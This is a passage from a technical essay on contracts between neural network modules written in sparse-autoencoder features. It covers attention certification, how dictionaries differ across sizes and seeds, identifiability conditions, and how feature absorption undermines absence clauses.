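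Their method raised the share of certified images from 20% to 78% on small classifiers distinguishing handwritten 0s from 1s, with pixels allowed to change by up to 0.03. With all ten digits, the share rose from 0.1% to only 1.2%. No method that uses only score intervals can do better at this step, so further progress requires information that the intervals omit, such as whether a token's value falls when its score rises.

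Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, showed that the difficulty comes from the attention scores, not the softmax. Finding a head's exact worst case is NP-hard if the reading token and one other token both vary in boxes. Once the scores can move by a constant amount, no efficient method can always approximate the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP. Some trained heads may still be easy to bound, but these results cover the compositional plan's setting, where every token varies in a box.

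An efficient algorithm finds the exact worst case if the reading token is fixed, or if every token comes from an explicit list, such as a word's synonyms, even though the number of combinations is enormous. The list approach would suit the first layer of a network. In later layers, each token's vector depends on the choices made for all the earlier words, so the lists grow with the number of combinations.

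For the general case, Ataei built a bound that tracks scores and values together and tested it on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. When each token's vector could move by up to 0.2% of its length, the bound was always within 10% of the output's true range. When the vector could move by up to 1%, the bound was that tight in only 37% of cases. CROWN, a standard and much faster method, gave bounds that were typically 4 to 22 times looser.

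Paraphrases probably move the vectors further than that. The median half-width of a paraphrase box at layer 6 is 0.69, and a shift of that size in just one entry is already 1.2% of the typical centred length of 58. The comparison is rough because Ataei measured movement after layer normalisation.

The tighter bound is also slow. Each run covers one head, one reading token and one direction of the output, and took a median of 22 seconds on five-token prompts and 382 seconds on thirteen-token prompts. A box around the output of GPT-2 small's attention layer needs an upper and a lower limit on 768 entries for each of 12 heads. That is 18,432 runs, or nearly five days for a single token in a five-token prompt, if the runs share no work.

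A feature contract could need far fewer runs. With a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, the condition z₁ ≥ 3 constrains only one direction of h, so bounding the attention layer's effect on that direction takes one run per head. The proof would still have to cover layer normalisation and the MLP layer, and Ataei leaves certification through several layers to future work. Bounding the reconstruction residual would also still take many runs, because a limit on its length constrains every direction.

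## Whether a contract survives a change of dictionary

Every contract so far has used a single SAE. Researchers often train a new SAE for the same interface, with more features, a different activation function or only a different random seed. If the new dictionary has no equivalent of feature 1, a contract that requires z₁ ≥ 3 needs either the old SAE or a translation.

### Narrower features and new ones

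A larger dictionary often has several narrow features where a smaller one had a single broad feature. This is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary it split into three features, one active on letters, one on digits and one on encoded ASCII text.

Splitting is only part of what happens when a dictionary grows. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann, Leask and colleagues, 2024) compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features at the same layer of GPT-2 small. Of the larger SAE's features, 879 had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.7 to some feature in the smaller SAE, and 657 did not.

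They then added the larger SAE's features to the smaller SAE one at a time. Of the 657 without a close match, 628 reduced the reconstruction error, so they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Of the 879 with a close match, 598 increased the error, because the smaller SAE already represented the same information and adding them counted it twice.

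By this test, the cosine threshold put about one in five features in the wrong group. A contract writer who uses cosine similarity to list a feature's children should therefore expect to miss some and wrongly include others.

### Features made of other features

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, define canonical units as a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature breaks down into others. They found that larger SAEs contain features that smaller ones lack, which shows that the smaller ones are incomplete. They also found features in larger SAEs that closely matched several features in a smaller one, which suggests that a large dictionary can combine features as well as split them.

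They illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, and need only one for the blue square. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined features even if the network stores colour and shape separately.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them for each direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for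 guessing.

The evidence suggests that the large SAE's features are combinations, but it isn't conclusive. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the features' directions. A direction can be close to a sum of others while the network still uses it as a single unit, and the experiment didn't test how later layers use the directions. But the meta-SAE's features closely resembled those of ordinary SAEs of a similar size, so the large and small dictionaries seem to describe much of the same information at different levels of detail.

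### Translating a clause

Suppose a contract requires feature a to be at least 3, and a larger dictionary replaces a with children whose directions have length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with a's direction. A child that fires at 3 contributes only 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 along a's direction, so a threshold of 3 on the child is too low. The child would have to fire at about 3.33 to contribute 3.

Raising the threshold isn't enough to make the old contract apply, because the child's direction also differs from its parent's. At an activation of 3, the child's component perpendicular to the parent has length 3 × √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 1.31. The old dictionary may have no feature for that component, which would then go into the reconstruction residual. The four-dimensional contract needed an error bound below 1.25, so this child alone would exceed the limit.

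Module B's side therefore has to be proved again with the children's own directions. In that example, w = (1, 1, 1, 1) and the parent's direction was (1, 0, 0, 0). Let its two children be

$$c_1 = (0.9,\,0,\,0.436,\,0), \qquad c_2 = (0.9,\,0,\,-0.436,\,0).$$

We can tell little about how a child affects the answer from a cosine similarity of 0.9 with its parent. Both children have that similarity, but w·c₁ = 1.336 and w·c₂ = 0.464. With feature 2 at most 0.5 and ε = 0.4, the parent guaranteed a margin of 1.7 at an activation of 3. At the same activation, the first child guarantees 2.71 and the second only 0.09. To guarantee a margin of 1.7, the first child's activation has to reach 2.25 and the second's 6.46.

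#### When "or" is enough

The simplest translation is the disjunction "c₁ is at least 2.25 or c₂ is at least 6.46". B's proof splits into one case per child, and each case is no harder than before. A's proof is harder because it must show that at least one child reaches its threshold, possibly without establishing which one.

The disjunction works if one of the children always reaches its threshold when the parent would have reached 3. It fails if the parent's activation is split between them. When both children fire at 1.67, their sum is (3, 0, 0, 0), the same vector that the parent gave at 3. Neither child is near its threshold, so the disjunction rejects a vector that the old contract accepted. A commenter on the stitching post asked the same question about real features: are the children of a split feature separate variations on a theme, or corners of a shared subspace, as red, green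 and blue are for colour? The commenter noted that this could be tested by checking how often the children occur together.

For children that occur together, a weighted sum is the better condition:

$$1.336\,z_{c_1} + 0.464\,z_{c_2} \ge 3.$$

In this example, the weighted condition accepts the mixed vector and still guarantees a margin of 1.7. But its weights come from w, which puts B's weights into A's guarantee. A neutral version, 0.9z_{c₁} + 0.9z_{c₂} ≥ 3, uses only the parent's direction and keeps the modules independent. Its guaranteed margin is only 0.25, because the whole sum might come from the second child.

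An upper limit needs a different translation, because the clause "feature 2 is at most 0.5" has to hold for all of feature 2's children together. If three children each have an activation of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.9 with the parent's direction, they add up to 1.35 along that direction, so limiting each child to 0.5 would be too weak.

#### When the children don't cover the parent

A list of children can also miss cases that the parent covered. Base64 text contains the symbols "+" and "/" as well as letters and digits, and the labels of the three base64 features don't guarantee that one of them fires on a token made up only of symbols. A feature below the cosine threshold may cover some of the parent's cases, or a more specific feature may absorb them.

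Combined features make the list harder to define. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular, a "blue square" feature halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each. It is a child of both, and at strength 3 it contributes only 2.1 along each of their directions.

A general translation would write each direction of the new dictionary in terms of the old one. Suppose the new SAE gives h = W′z′ + e′, and each new direction is a combination tⱼ of old directions plus a remainder rⱼ. Ignoring offsets,

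$$h = W_{\text{dec}}\sum_j z'_j\,t_j \;+\; \sum_j z'_j\,r_j + e', \qquad \varepsilon \le \sum_j z'_j\,\lVert r_j\rVert + \varepsilon'.$$

The meta-SAE is nearly such a translation, since Leask and colleagues could replace its directions with the closest ones from an ordinary SAE and lose little accuracy. They didn't use it to translate contracts, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the error. With 45% of the variance unexplained, a typical remainder has a length of about 0.67. One feature at strength 3 would then add about 2 to the error bound, and around 42 features are active at a time in the SAE they decomposed, so translating the whole code this way would probably give a vacuous bound.

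### The same data with another seed

Two dictionaries can differ even when they have the same size and the same training data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on an MLP layer of the small language model Pythia 160M. They trained each SAE on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, varying only the random initial weights. They then paired the features of two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

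Only 42% of the features were shared between runs. For SAEs with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. With nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. The overlap fell as dictionaries grew, so larger SAEs don't seem to bring the runs closer to a common set of features.

Some unmatched features are easy to label. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it fired. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and a vague label about characters inside longer words. If a contract named the first feature, no single feature in the second SAE could replace it.

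Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more encouraging picture. They trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others, requiring only that some decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The results depended on the type of SAE:

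| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

This gives contract writers another reason to avoid TopK, which already makes a condition on one feature depend on all the others. The ReLU SAE is by far the most stable, but it has a larger reconstruction residual. More training reduced the share of unstable features in the TopK SAEs, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

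The unstable features also mattered less. Removing a random set of stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. A contract limited to stable features would therefore lose relatively little. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs and built new SAEs from the most stable ones. After brief further training, these SAEs explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones.

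The unstable features of different runs span similar subspaces, though their individual directions differ. In a test with synthetic data, features confined to a two-dimensional plane reappeared in only about 25% of runs, while unconstrained features reappeared almost every time. A contract could refer to the plane itself, for example by limiting the length of h's projection onto it. That condition wouldn't depend on which directions an SAE learned within the plane. But in GPT-2 the effective dimension of the unstable features' span was about 60% of the residual stream's, so a condition on the whole span would be almost uninformative.

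#### Matching directions and matching effects

Two features with similar directions can still fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether removing matched features has similar effects in two image encoders, networks that turn an image into activation vectors. Li removed a feature's contribution at one layer, separately removed that of its match in an SAE trained from another seed, and compared the changes in the final output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half as large as the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the encoder, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when the second SAE's decoder directions were random.

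At the layer itself, the squared difference between the two contributions, relative to the first, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where c is the cosine of the two directions, ρ measures how well the activations agree across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With c = 0.9 and identical activations, the result is 0.2, which is just inside Li's limit of 0.25. If ρ is also 0.9, it rises to 0.38. Li's test is an average over images, so even a pair that passes may differ greatly on one of them, which a worst-case translation would have to allow for.

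### Fixing the dictionary in the proof

A defender of feature contracts can reply that a proof doesn't need a unique dictionary. The SAE's weights can be part of the theorem, like the weights of a specification network. The condition z₁ ≥ 3 then defines a fixed set of activation vectors, and training another SAE doesn't change that set or the network. A contract proved with one dictionary therefore stays true even if another seed gives different features or another SAE splits them.

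This reply is correct, but it makes contracts less useful for replacing modules. Hoare's argument for replacing a subroutine assumes that the new one can meet the old contract. To meet it, a developer who retrains module A would have to prove the guarantee in the variables of an SAE trained on the old module's activations. That SAE may reconstruct the new activations less well, which would increase ε.

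Contracts are also harder to compare when they use different SAEs. Two teams may prove contracts for the same interface that both include a clause labelled "the sentence contains a negation", but the clauses may describe different sets of vectors. To show that one contract implies the other, someone has to translate between the dictionaries or give a verifier both encoders. A team could also train several SAEs and publish the proof from the one whose labels look most reassuring. The theorem would still be true, but the labels would be weaker evidence about the model.

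Finally, a fixed dictionary doesn't support the claim that the variables are the model's own, but stability across seeds is some evidence for it. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although automatic labelling could still give the features high scores. But a stable feature could also come from a bias that all SAEs of one type share.

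### Conditions for a unique dictionary

Fixing a dictionary would have much smaller drawbacks if training always led to the same one. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that this is nearly true under certain conditions. If two SAEs meet them, their directions and codes match, apart from small errors, after reordering the features and flipping some signs. (The paper allows negative activations, so a direction and its opposite count as the same feature.) This is stronger than the result in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, which shows that the sparse code is unique when the dictionary is fixed and the reconstruction is exact. A stable dictionary alone isn't enough, since one vector can have several codes in the same dictionary.

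The main conditions are:

- The decoder roughly preserves the length of any code built from the features active on two inputs. If the code z has length 1, the squared length of W_dec z is between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. Features that occur together must therefore be far from parallel.
- For every feature, there are two inputs that share that feature and no other.
- The codes that use a given set of k features vary in all k dimensions.
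- The reconstruction error is below a fixed limit on every input.

#### The assumption that needed repair

After a conference accepted the paper, Nelson and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to help them begin formalizing the proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step. They found that their assumption about variety in the codes was too weak.

The original assumption required k inputs that have the same active features and codes pointing in sufficiently different directions. Take k = 2 and two inputs with codes (3, 1) and (1, 3) on features 1 and 2. The two inputs determine a plane. If the second SAE also uses one pair of features for both inputs, the plane of that pair must pass close to both, so it nearly coincides with the first plane. But if the second SAE uses a different pair for each input, each pair's plane only has to pass close to one input and can tilt freely around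 it. The proof needed inputs that share a set of active features in both SAEs, and the assumption didn't guarantee them.

The theorem's conclusion holds under the repaired assumption that the codes for each set of features fill a region with positive volume. The second SAE has only finitely many sets of k features, so at least one of them must cover a positive-volume part of that region, and that part contains k sufficiently different codes.

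Lean checks only part of the repair. The checked proof starts from a version of the condition stated without probabilities, and the step from the new assumption to that version was done only on paper. The Lean proof also showed that the bounds don't need two of the original assumptions, including the requirement that the codes be the best possible for their active features.

#### Whether real activations meet the conditions

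Real activations don't meet the condition on the reconstruction error, and the gap is large. In the best case, with δ = 0, the theorem requires

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\zeta}{24\sqrt{k}},$$

where ζ measures how varied the codes are and can't exceed the length of a single code. Nelson and colleagues scaled their activation vectors to length 1 and used k = 40, so the error would have to stay below about 0.7% of the vector's length on every input. On Pythia-160M, their most accurate SAE had a mean squared error of 0.148, which corresponds to a typical error of 38%. The value of ζ that the repaired proof guarantees is also far below this best case. A dictionary of 4,096 features has about 10⁹⁶ possible sets of 40, and the proof can only assume that one of them covers at least that small a fraction of the region.

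The second condition is doubtful for a different reason. If a feature for animals is active whenever a feature for lions is, any two inputs that share the lion feature also share the animal feature, so the condition fails for lions. Such pairs of broad and narrow features are common in language, and feature splitting produces more of them.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing them doesn't prove that training will give different dictionaries. Nelson and colleagues measured agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds. On noiseless synthetic data, their best SAE recovered almost the same dictionary and codes every time. On Pythia-160M, matched directions from standard TopK SAEs had an average cosine of 0.81, and two SAEs shared only about 23 of the 40 active features for a typical input. Allowing negative activations raised the number of shared features to about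 31. A more powerful encoder, which had been crucial on the synthetic data, lowered the reconstruction error, but agreement was slightly worse than for the standard SAEs.

Even if real activations met all its conditions, the theorem would apply only to SAEs with the same dictionary size and k. The six-feature dictionary of colours and shapes and the nine-feature dictionary of combinations could each be unique at its own size, but a contract written in one would still need to be translated into the other.

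## Whether an inactive feature means an absent concept

A fixed dictionary determines which activation vectors satisfy a clause such as z₂ ≤ 0.5, but not what those vectors have in common. The clause rules out a negation only if feature 2 exceeds 0.5 on every sentence that contains one. Feature absorption can violate this condition even when the SAE reconstructs h perfectly.

### The feature for words that start with S

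In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied absorption by having Gemma 2 2B name the first letter of a word, a task whose answers are easy to check. Each prompt gave a few solved examples and then a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the word's token, using 80% of the words. On the other 20%, they compared the probes with features from DeepMind's public Gemma Scope SAEs, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 features. For most letters, one or two features clearly aligned with the probe, but no SAE classified the words as well as the probes did.

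In one SAE at layer 3, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. It is active on most of them but not on "short", although the S probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which fires on "short" and "SHORT", is active instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as feature 6510 does on other words.

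To find out whether the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues set each active feature to zero in turn, leaving the reconstruction residual in place. They measured the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the other letters. Removing feature 1085 changed this difference by more than 6, while removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. After they took the S component out of feature 1085's direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model evidently used the information that "short" starts with S, but the SAE had put that information in a feature that anyone would label "short".

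### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. On the word "short", the activation vector is h = s + t. An SAE can represent it in two ways:

| | Direction of the S feature | Direction of the "short" feature | Code on "short" | Active features | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
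| Separate features | s | t | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Absorbed feature | s | (s + t)/√2 | (0, √2) | 1 | 1.41 |

Both codes reconstruct s + t exactly. On other S words, where h = s, both dictionaries use only the S feature, at strength 1. The reconstruction term in the training loss is therefore the same for both, and the sparsity term favours absorption. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *C²R* for the L1 penalty, which grows with total activation, and for TopK, where absorption frees a slot that the SAE can use to reduce error elsewhere. A penalty on the number of active features also favours absorption.

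The encoder can implement this easily. If the S feature's encoder direction is s − t, its output is 1 on h = s and 0 on h = s + t. In their proof, Chanin and colleagues let the encoder direction be s − δt, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), and the absorbing direction be t + δs. On "short", the S feature's activation is then 1 − δ and the reconstruction stays perfect. The total activation is 2 − δ, which falls to 1 instead of 1.41 because they don't rescale the absorbing direction to length 1. With rescaling, the total is

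$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which also falls steadily as δ grows. Training therefore doesn't have to cross a barrier, because even a little absorption lowers the penalty.

The argument assumes that the specific property ("short") never occurs without the general one ("starts with S") and that both always have the same strength. Chanin and colleagues trained small SAEs on synthetic data that relaxed these assumptions. When the strength of the general property varied, the SAE learned what they call partial absorption. With the specific property present at strength 1, the general feature's activation was 0.22, 0.12 and 0 when the general property's true strength was 1.00, 0.90 and 0.75. When the specific property occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1. A clause requiring the feature to be at most 0.5 would be satisfied in the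 first three cases and violated in the last, although the general property was present in all four.

### How often it happens

Chanin and colleagues count a word as absorbed if the probe gets its letter right, all the main features for that letter are off, and zeroing one other feature affects the answer far more than zeroing any of the rest. That other feature must also point at least slightly towards the probe's direction. A letter can have several main features because of splitting, such as one for "L" and one for "l". The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe gets right.

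"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs trained for the study on two language models other than Gemma 2 2B. Absorption rates were higher in SAEs with larger dictionaries and sparser codes. The paper describes its rates as an underestimate, since the metric ignores general features that fire weakly and cases where several features share the absorption. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the word's first letter to the last token of the prompt, and changing the word's own activations no longer affects the answer.

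Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark they ran on more than 200 SAEs, replaced the zeroing test with a calculation that works at every layer. Let p be the probe's direction, and call zᵢ(dᵢ·p) the contribution of feature i. For a word whose main features supply less of the probe direction than h contains, the score is

$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{\text{contribution of absorbing features}}{\text{contribution of absorbing features} + \text{contribution of main features}}.$$

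If the main S feature contributes 4 and other features contribute 6, the score is 0.6. The older metric would not count this word, because the main feature is on. A score of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the main feature is off on 60% of words. The new score captures partial absorption and absorption by several features together, but the benchmark's settings include no minimum alignment between an absorbing feature and the probe. Any feature with a positive contribution counts, even one that overlaps with p by chance.

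### Presence clauses and absence clauses

The word "short" starts with S, but the S feature is off on it even though the reconstruction residual is zero. A smaller ε can't fix this, because the error term accounts only for the numerical difference between h and ĥ, not for whether a feature matches its label.

Absorption makes a feature miss cases but doesn't make it fire on wrong ones. In the example, the S feature is active only when s is present, so an active feature still implies that the word starts with S, but an inactive feature doesn't imply that it starts with something else. The presence clause therefore depends on the feature's precision (the share of the words it fires on that start with S), while the absence clause depends on its recall (the share of S words it fires on).

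Real features have imperfect precision and recall. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter features tend to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active features, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many. A contract writer might therefore prefer a sparse SAE for presence clauses and a denser one for absence clauses. The example contract has one clause of each kind, so neither SAE suits both.

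Presence clauses lose some coverage. Suppose feature 1 stands for "the question asks for a capital city" and a feature for questions about France has absorbed part of it. Module A then can't guarantee z₁ ≥ 3 on every question about a capital, so its proof fails, which is inconvenient but noticeable. With an absence clause, module A can still prove z₂ ≤ 0.5 on sentences where a more specific feature has absorbed the negation, and a reader will wrongly take this as proof that the negation is absent.

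#### A precondition that forbids a concept

A precondition usually forbids a concept because module B fails when the concept is present. Take the four-dimensional example again, with w = (1, 1, 1, 1), d₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0) and d₂ = (0, −1, 0, 0), where feature 2 stands for negation. Let t = (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2 be the direction for the word "never", which has no effect on the answer margin. A third feature has absorbed the negation on that word, so its direction is d₃ = (d₂ + t)/√2. If the negation and the word are both present at strength 4, then

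$$h = 3d_1 + 4d_2 + 4t = 3d_1 + 4\sqrt{2}\,d_3, \qquad w\cdot h = 3 - 4 = -1.$$

The code has z₁ = 3, z₂ = 0 and z₃ ≈ 5.66, and the residual is zero. Both clauses of the precondition hold, but the answer is wrong. No other non-negative code in this dictionary gives exactly the same vector, because the dictionary has no separate feature for t.

A sound proof method would not certify this contract, because d₃ lowers the margin. B's prover would have to limit z₃ to less than about 2.4, with ε = 0.4, to keep the margin positive. The numerical guarantee therefore holds whichever feature carries the negation, but the proof does not guarantee that a concept is absent when the feature labeled with it is inactive. If a company uses "the harmful-intent feature is inactive" to decide which prompts to let through, or cites it as evidence that a model has no harmful intent, it will miss absorbed cases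 even though the proof is valid.

Sparsity can also erase specific features. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a general feature that replaces its specific ones. If k specific features are active together, and each adds its own component of length α to a shared direction, the general feature can stand in for all of them with one active entry and a squared error of α²k. With a penalty λ per active feature, this is cheaper when

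$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For two specific features with α = 1, λ has to exceed 2. An inactive specific feature then also doesn't show that its concept is absent, but the residual has length 1.41, so a valid error bound has to grow, whereas it can be zero in the "short" example.

### Listing the absorbing features

The most direct repair is to add clauses for the absorbing features, such as "feature 6510 and feature 1085 are both off". Every absorbing feature implies the general concept, so requiring it to be off excludes only inputs that the contract was meant to exclude. However, it is difficult to list every absorbing feature.

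Cosine similarity with the probe narrows the search for absorbing features only a little. Most of the absorbing features that Chanin and colleagues detected had a cosine of about 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 entries, so two random directions in it typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. If the features of a 16,000-feature SAE pointed in random directions, well over a hundred would exceed 0.05 by chance. Testing each one by zeroing it requires prompts on which the model's output reveals the concept, and those are much harder to write for harmful intent than for first letters.

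The encoder may offer another clue. In the toy models, the general feature's encoder pointed partly against the direction it had lost, as s − t does, while its decoder stayed equal to s. Chanin and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry might help detect absorption, but warn that encoders and decoders can differ for other reasons. Even with a good detector, the list would cover only the absorbing features that someone had found. First letters are unusually easy to check because a researcher can go through the model's whole vocabulary, but nobody can go through every way to express a negation.

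### Putting the clause on the general feature's direction

Absorption changes the code but leaves the reconstruction the same. A clause could therefore limit how far the reconstruction extends along the general feature's decoder direction:

$$d_S\cdot\hat h = \sum_j z_j\,(d_S\cdot d_j) \le 0.5.$$

For "short", the sum is 1 + 0 = 1 with separate features and 0 + √2 × 0.71 ≈ 1 with the absorbed code, so the clause rejects the word in both cases. No one has to list the absorbing features, because the sum includes every feature in proportion to its overlap with d_S. In the negation example, d₂·ĥ is 4, so the clause excludes the input on which module B failed.

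Since d_S has length 1, d_S·h differs from d_S·ĥ by at most ε. If ε = 0.4, keeping d_S·ĥ at or below 0.1 guarantees that d_S·h is at most 0.5. Limiting d_S·h directly, with d_S as a probe direction, is simpler.

An absence clause has to use the decoder direction. The encoder direction of a JumpReLU feature can also serve as the variable in a contract, but under full absorption it is s − t, which gives 0 on "short". A contract that uses it therefore misses the concept there, just as the feature does.

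This is the best repair when the general feature's direction is the same as the concept's, as in the worked example. The two match less closely in real SAEs. Feature 6510's cosine with the S probe is only about 0.6, judging by the ratio Chanin and colleagues report. They also measured feature 1085's contribution along the probe, not along feature 6510, so their evidence supports a clause on the probe's direction more strongly than one on feature 6510's.

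Unrelated features also interfere with the clause. Suppose 59 features, the average number active in this SAE, are active at equal strength and their directions are random relative to d_S. Together they would typically shift d_S·ĥ by about 16% of one feature's activation, so a threshold at half of that activation would usually avoid false alarms. In a worst-case proof that uses only the activation ranges, the overlaps could add up to about one whole activation.

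### Dictionaries that absorb less

The other approach is to change the training. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several nested dictionaries at once. In their largest experiment, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the loss added up the errors of five reconstructions of h, the first using only the first 2,048 features, the second using only the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536.

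Suppose the S feature is among the first 2,048 and the "short" feature isn't. On the word "short", the smallest dictionary can't use the "short" feature. If the S feature is on, the small reconstruction is s and its squared error is 1. If the S feature is off, the squared error is 2. Turning it off still saves an active feature in the full dictionary, but it now increases the smallest dictionary's error. This protection against absorption depends on the general feature coming earlier in the order than the specific one. If both are among the first 2,048, every reconstruction can use both, and absorption lowers the training loss as much as before.

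Matryoshka SAEs worked in a toy model, where the general features stayed active regardless of which specific features were active. They also helped on a small model trained on children's stories. There, an ordinary SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had specific features for names and also kept a general feature for female words without such gaps.

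Bussmann and colleagues used the SAEBench tests on Gemma 2 2B to compare Matryoshka SAEs with BatchTopK SAEs of the same size. The table shows the results at an average of 40 active features. The residual lengths are relative to the centred activation vector.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Typical residual length | 53% | 55% |

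Using a Matryoshka SAE made the residual only about 3.5% longer, which is acceptable for a contract that needs an absence clause. Training took about 50% longer. The gap in the model's loss was small and mostly disappeared when more features were active. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption got worse with dictionary size in every design they tested, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. They also found less absorption in SAEs with more active features. Allowing more active features is a weaker remedy that takes less compute, but it makes contracts longer.

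A worst-case absence clause requires a rate of zero, so 0.05 is too high. An attacker who knows the dictionary could look for the words on which the general feature is off. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels, so a contract may still need translating after retraining.

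Later designs try to avoid the loss in reconstruction. OrtSAE penalises similarity between decoder directions, which makes a direction such as (s + t)/√2 costly because it has a cosine of 0.71 with s. Jin and colleagues instead penalise how a pair of similar features shares its activations across a batch. For each feature they take the square root of the sum of its squared activations over the batch, and add the two results. Suppose a batch contains ten words that start with S, one of which is "short":

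| | L1 penalty | Batch penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 10 + 1 = 11 | √10 + 1 ≈ 4.16 |
| Absorbed feature | 9 + 1.41 = 10.41 | 3 + 1.41 ≈ 4.41 |

The L1 penalty is lower with absorption, and the batch penalty is lower with separate features. Jin and colleagues weight the batch penalty by the similarity of the two directions so that it doesn't push unrelated features together. They report that their method reduces absorption and preserves reconstruction quality.

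Their proof that the penalty discourages absorption requires the general concept to be common enough compared with the specific one. In a batch with only two S words, one of them "short", the penalty is 2.41 for both arrangements. The condition held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked, and the exceptions were mostly pairs with weak absorption. Even where it holds, the proof shows only which way the penalty pushes training. A trained SAE could still have holes, so a contract writer would have to test each feature named in an absence clause.
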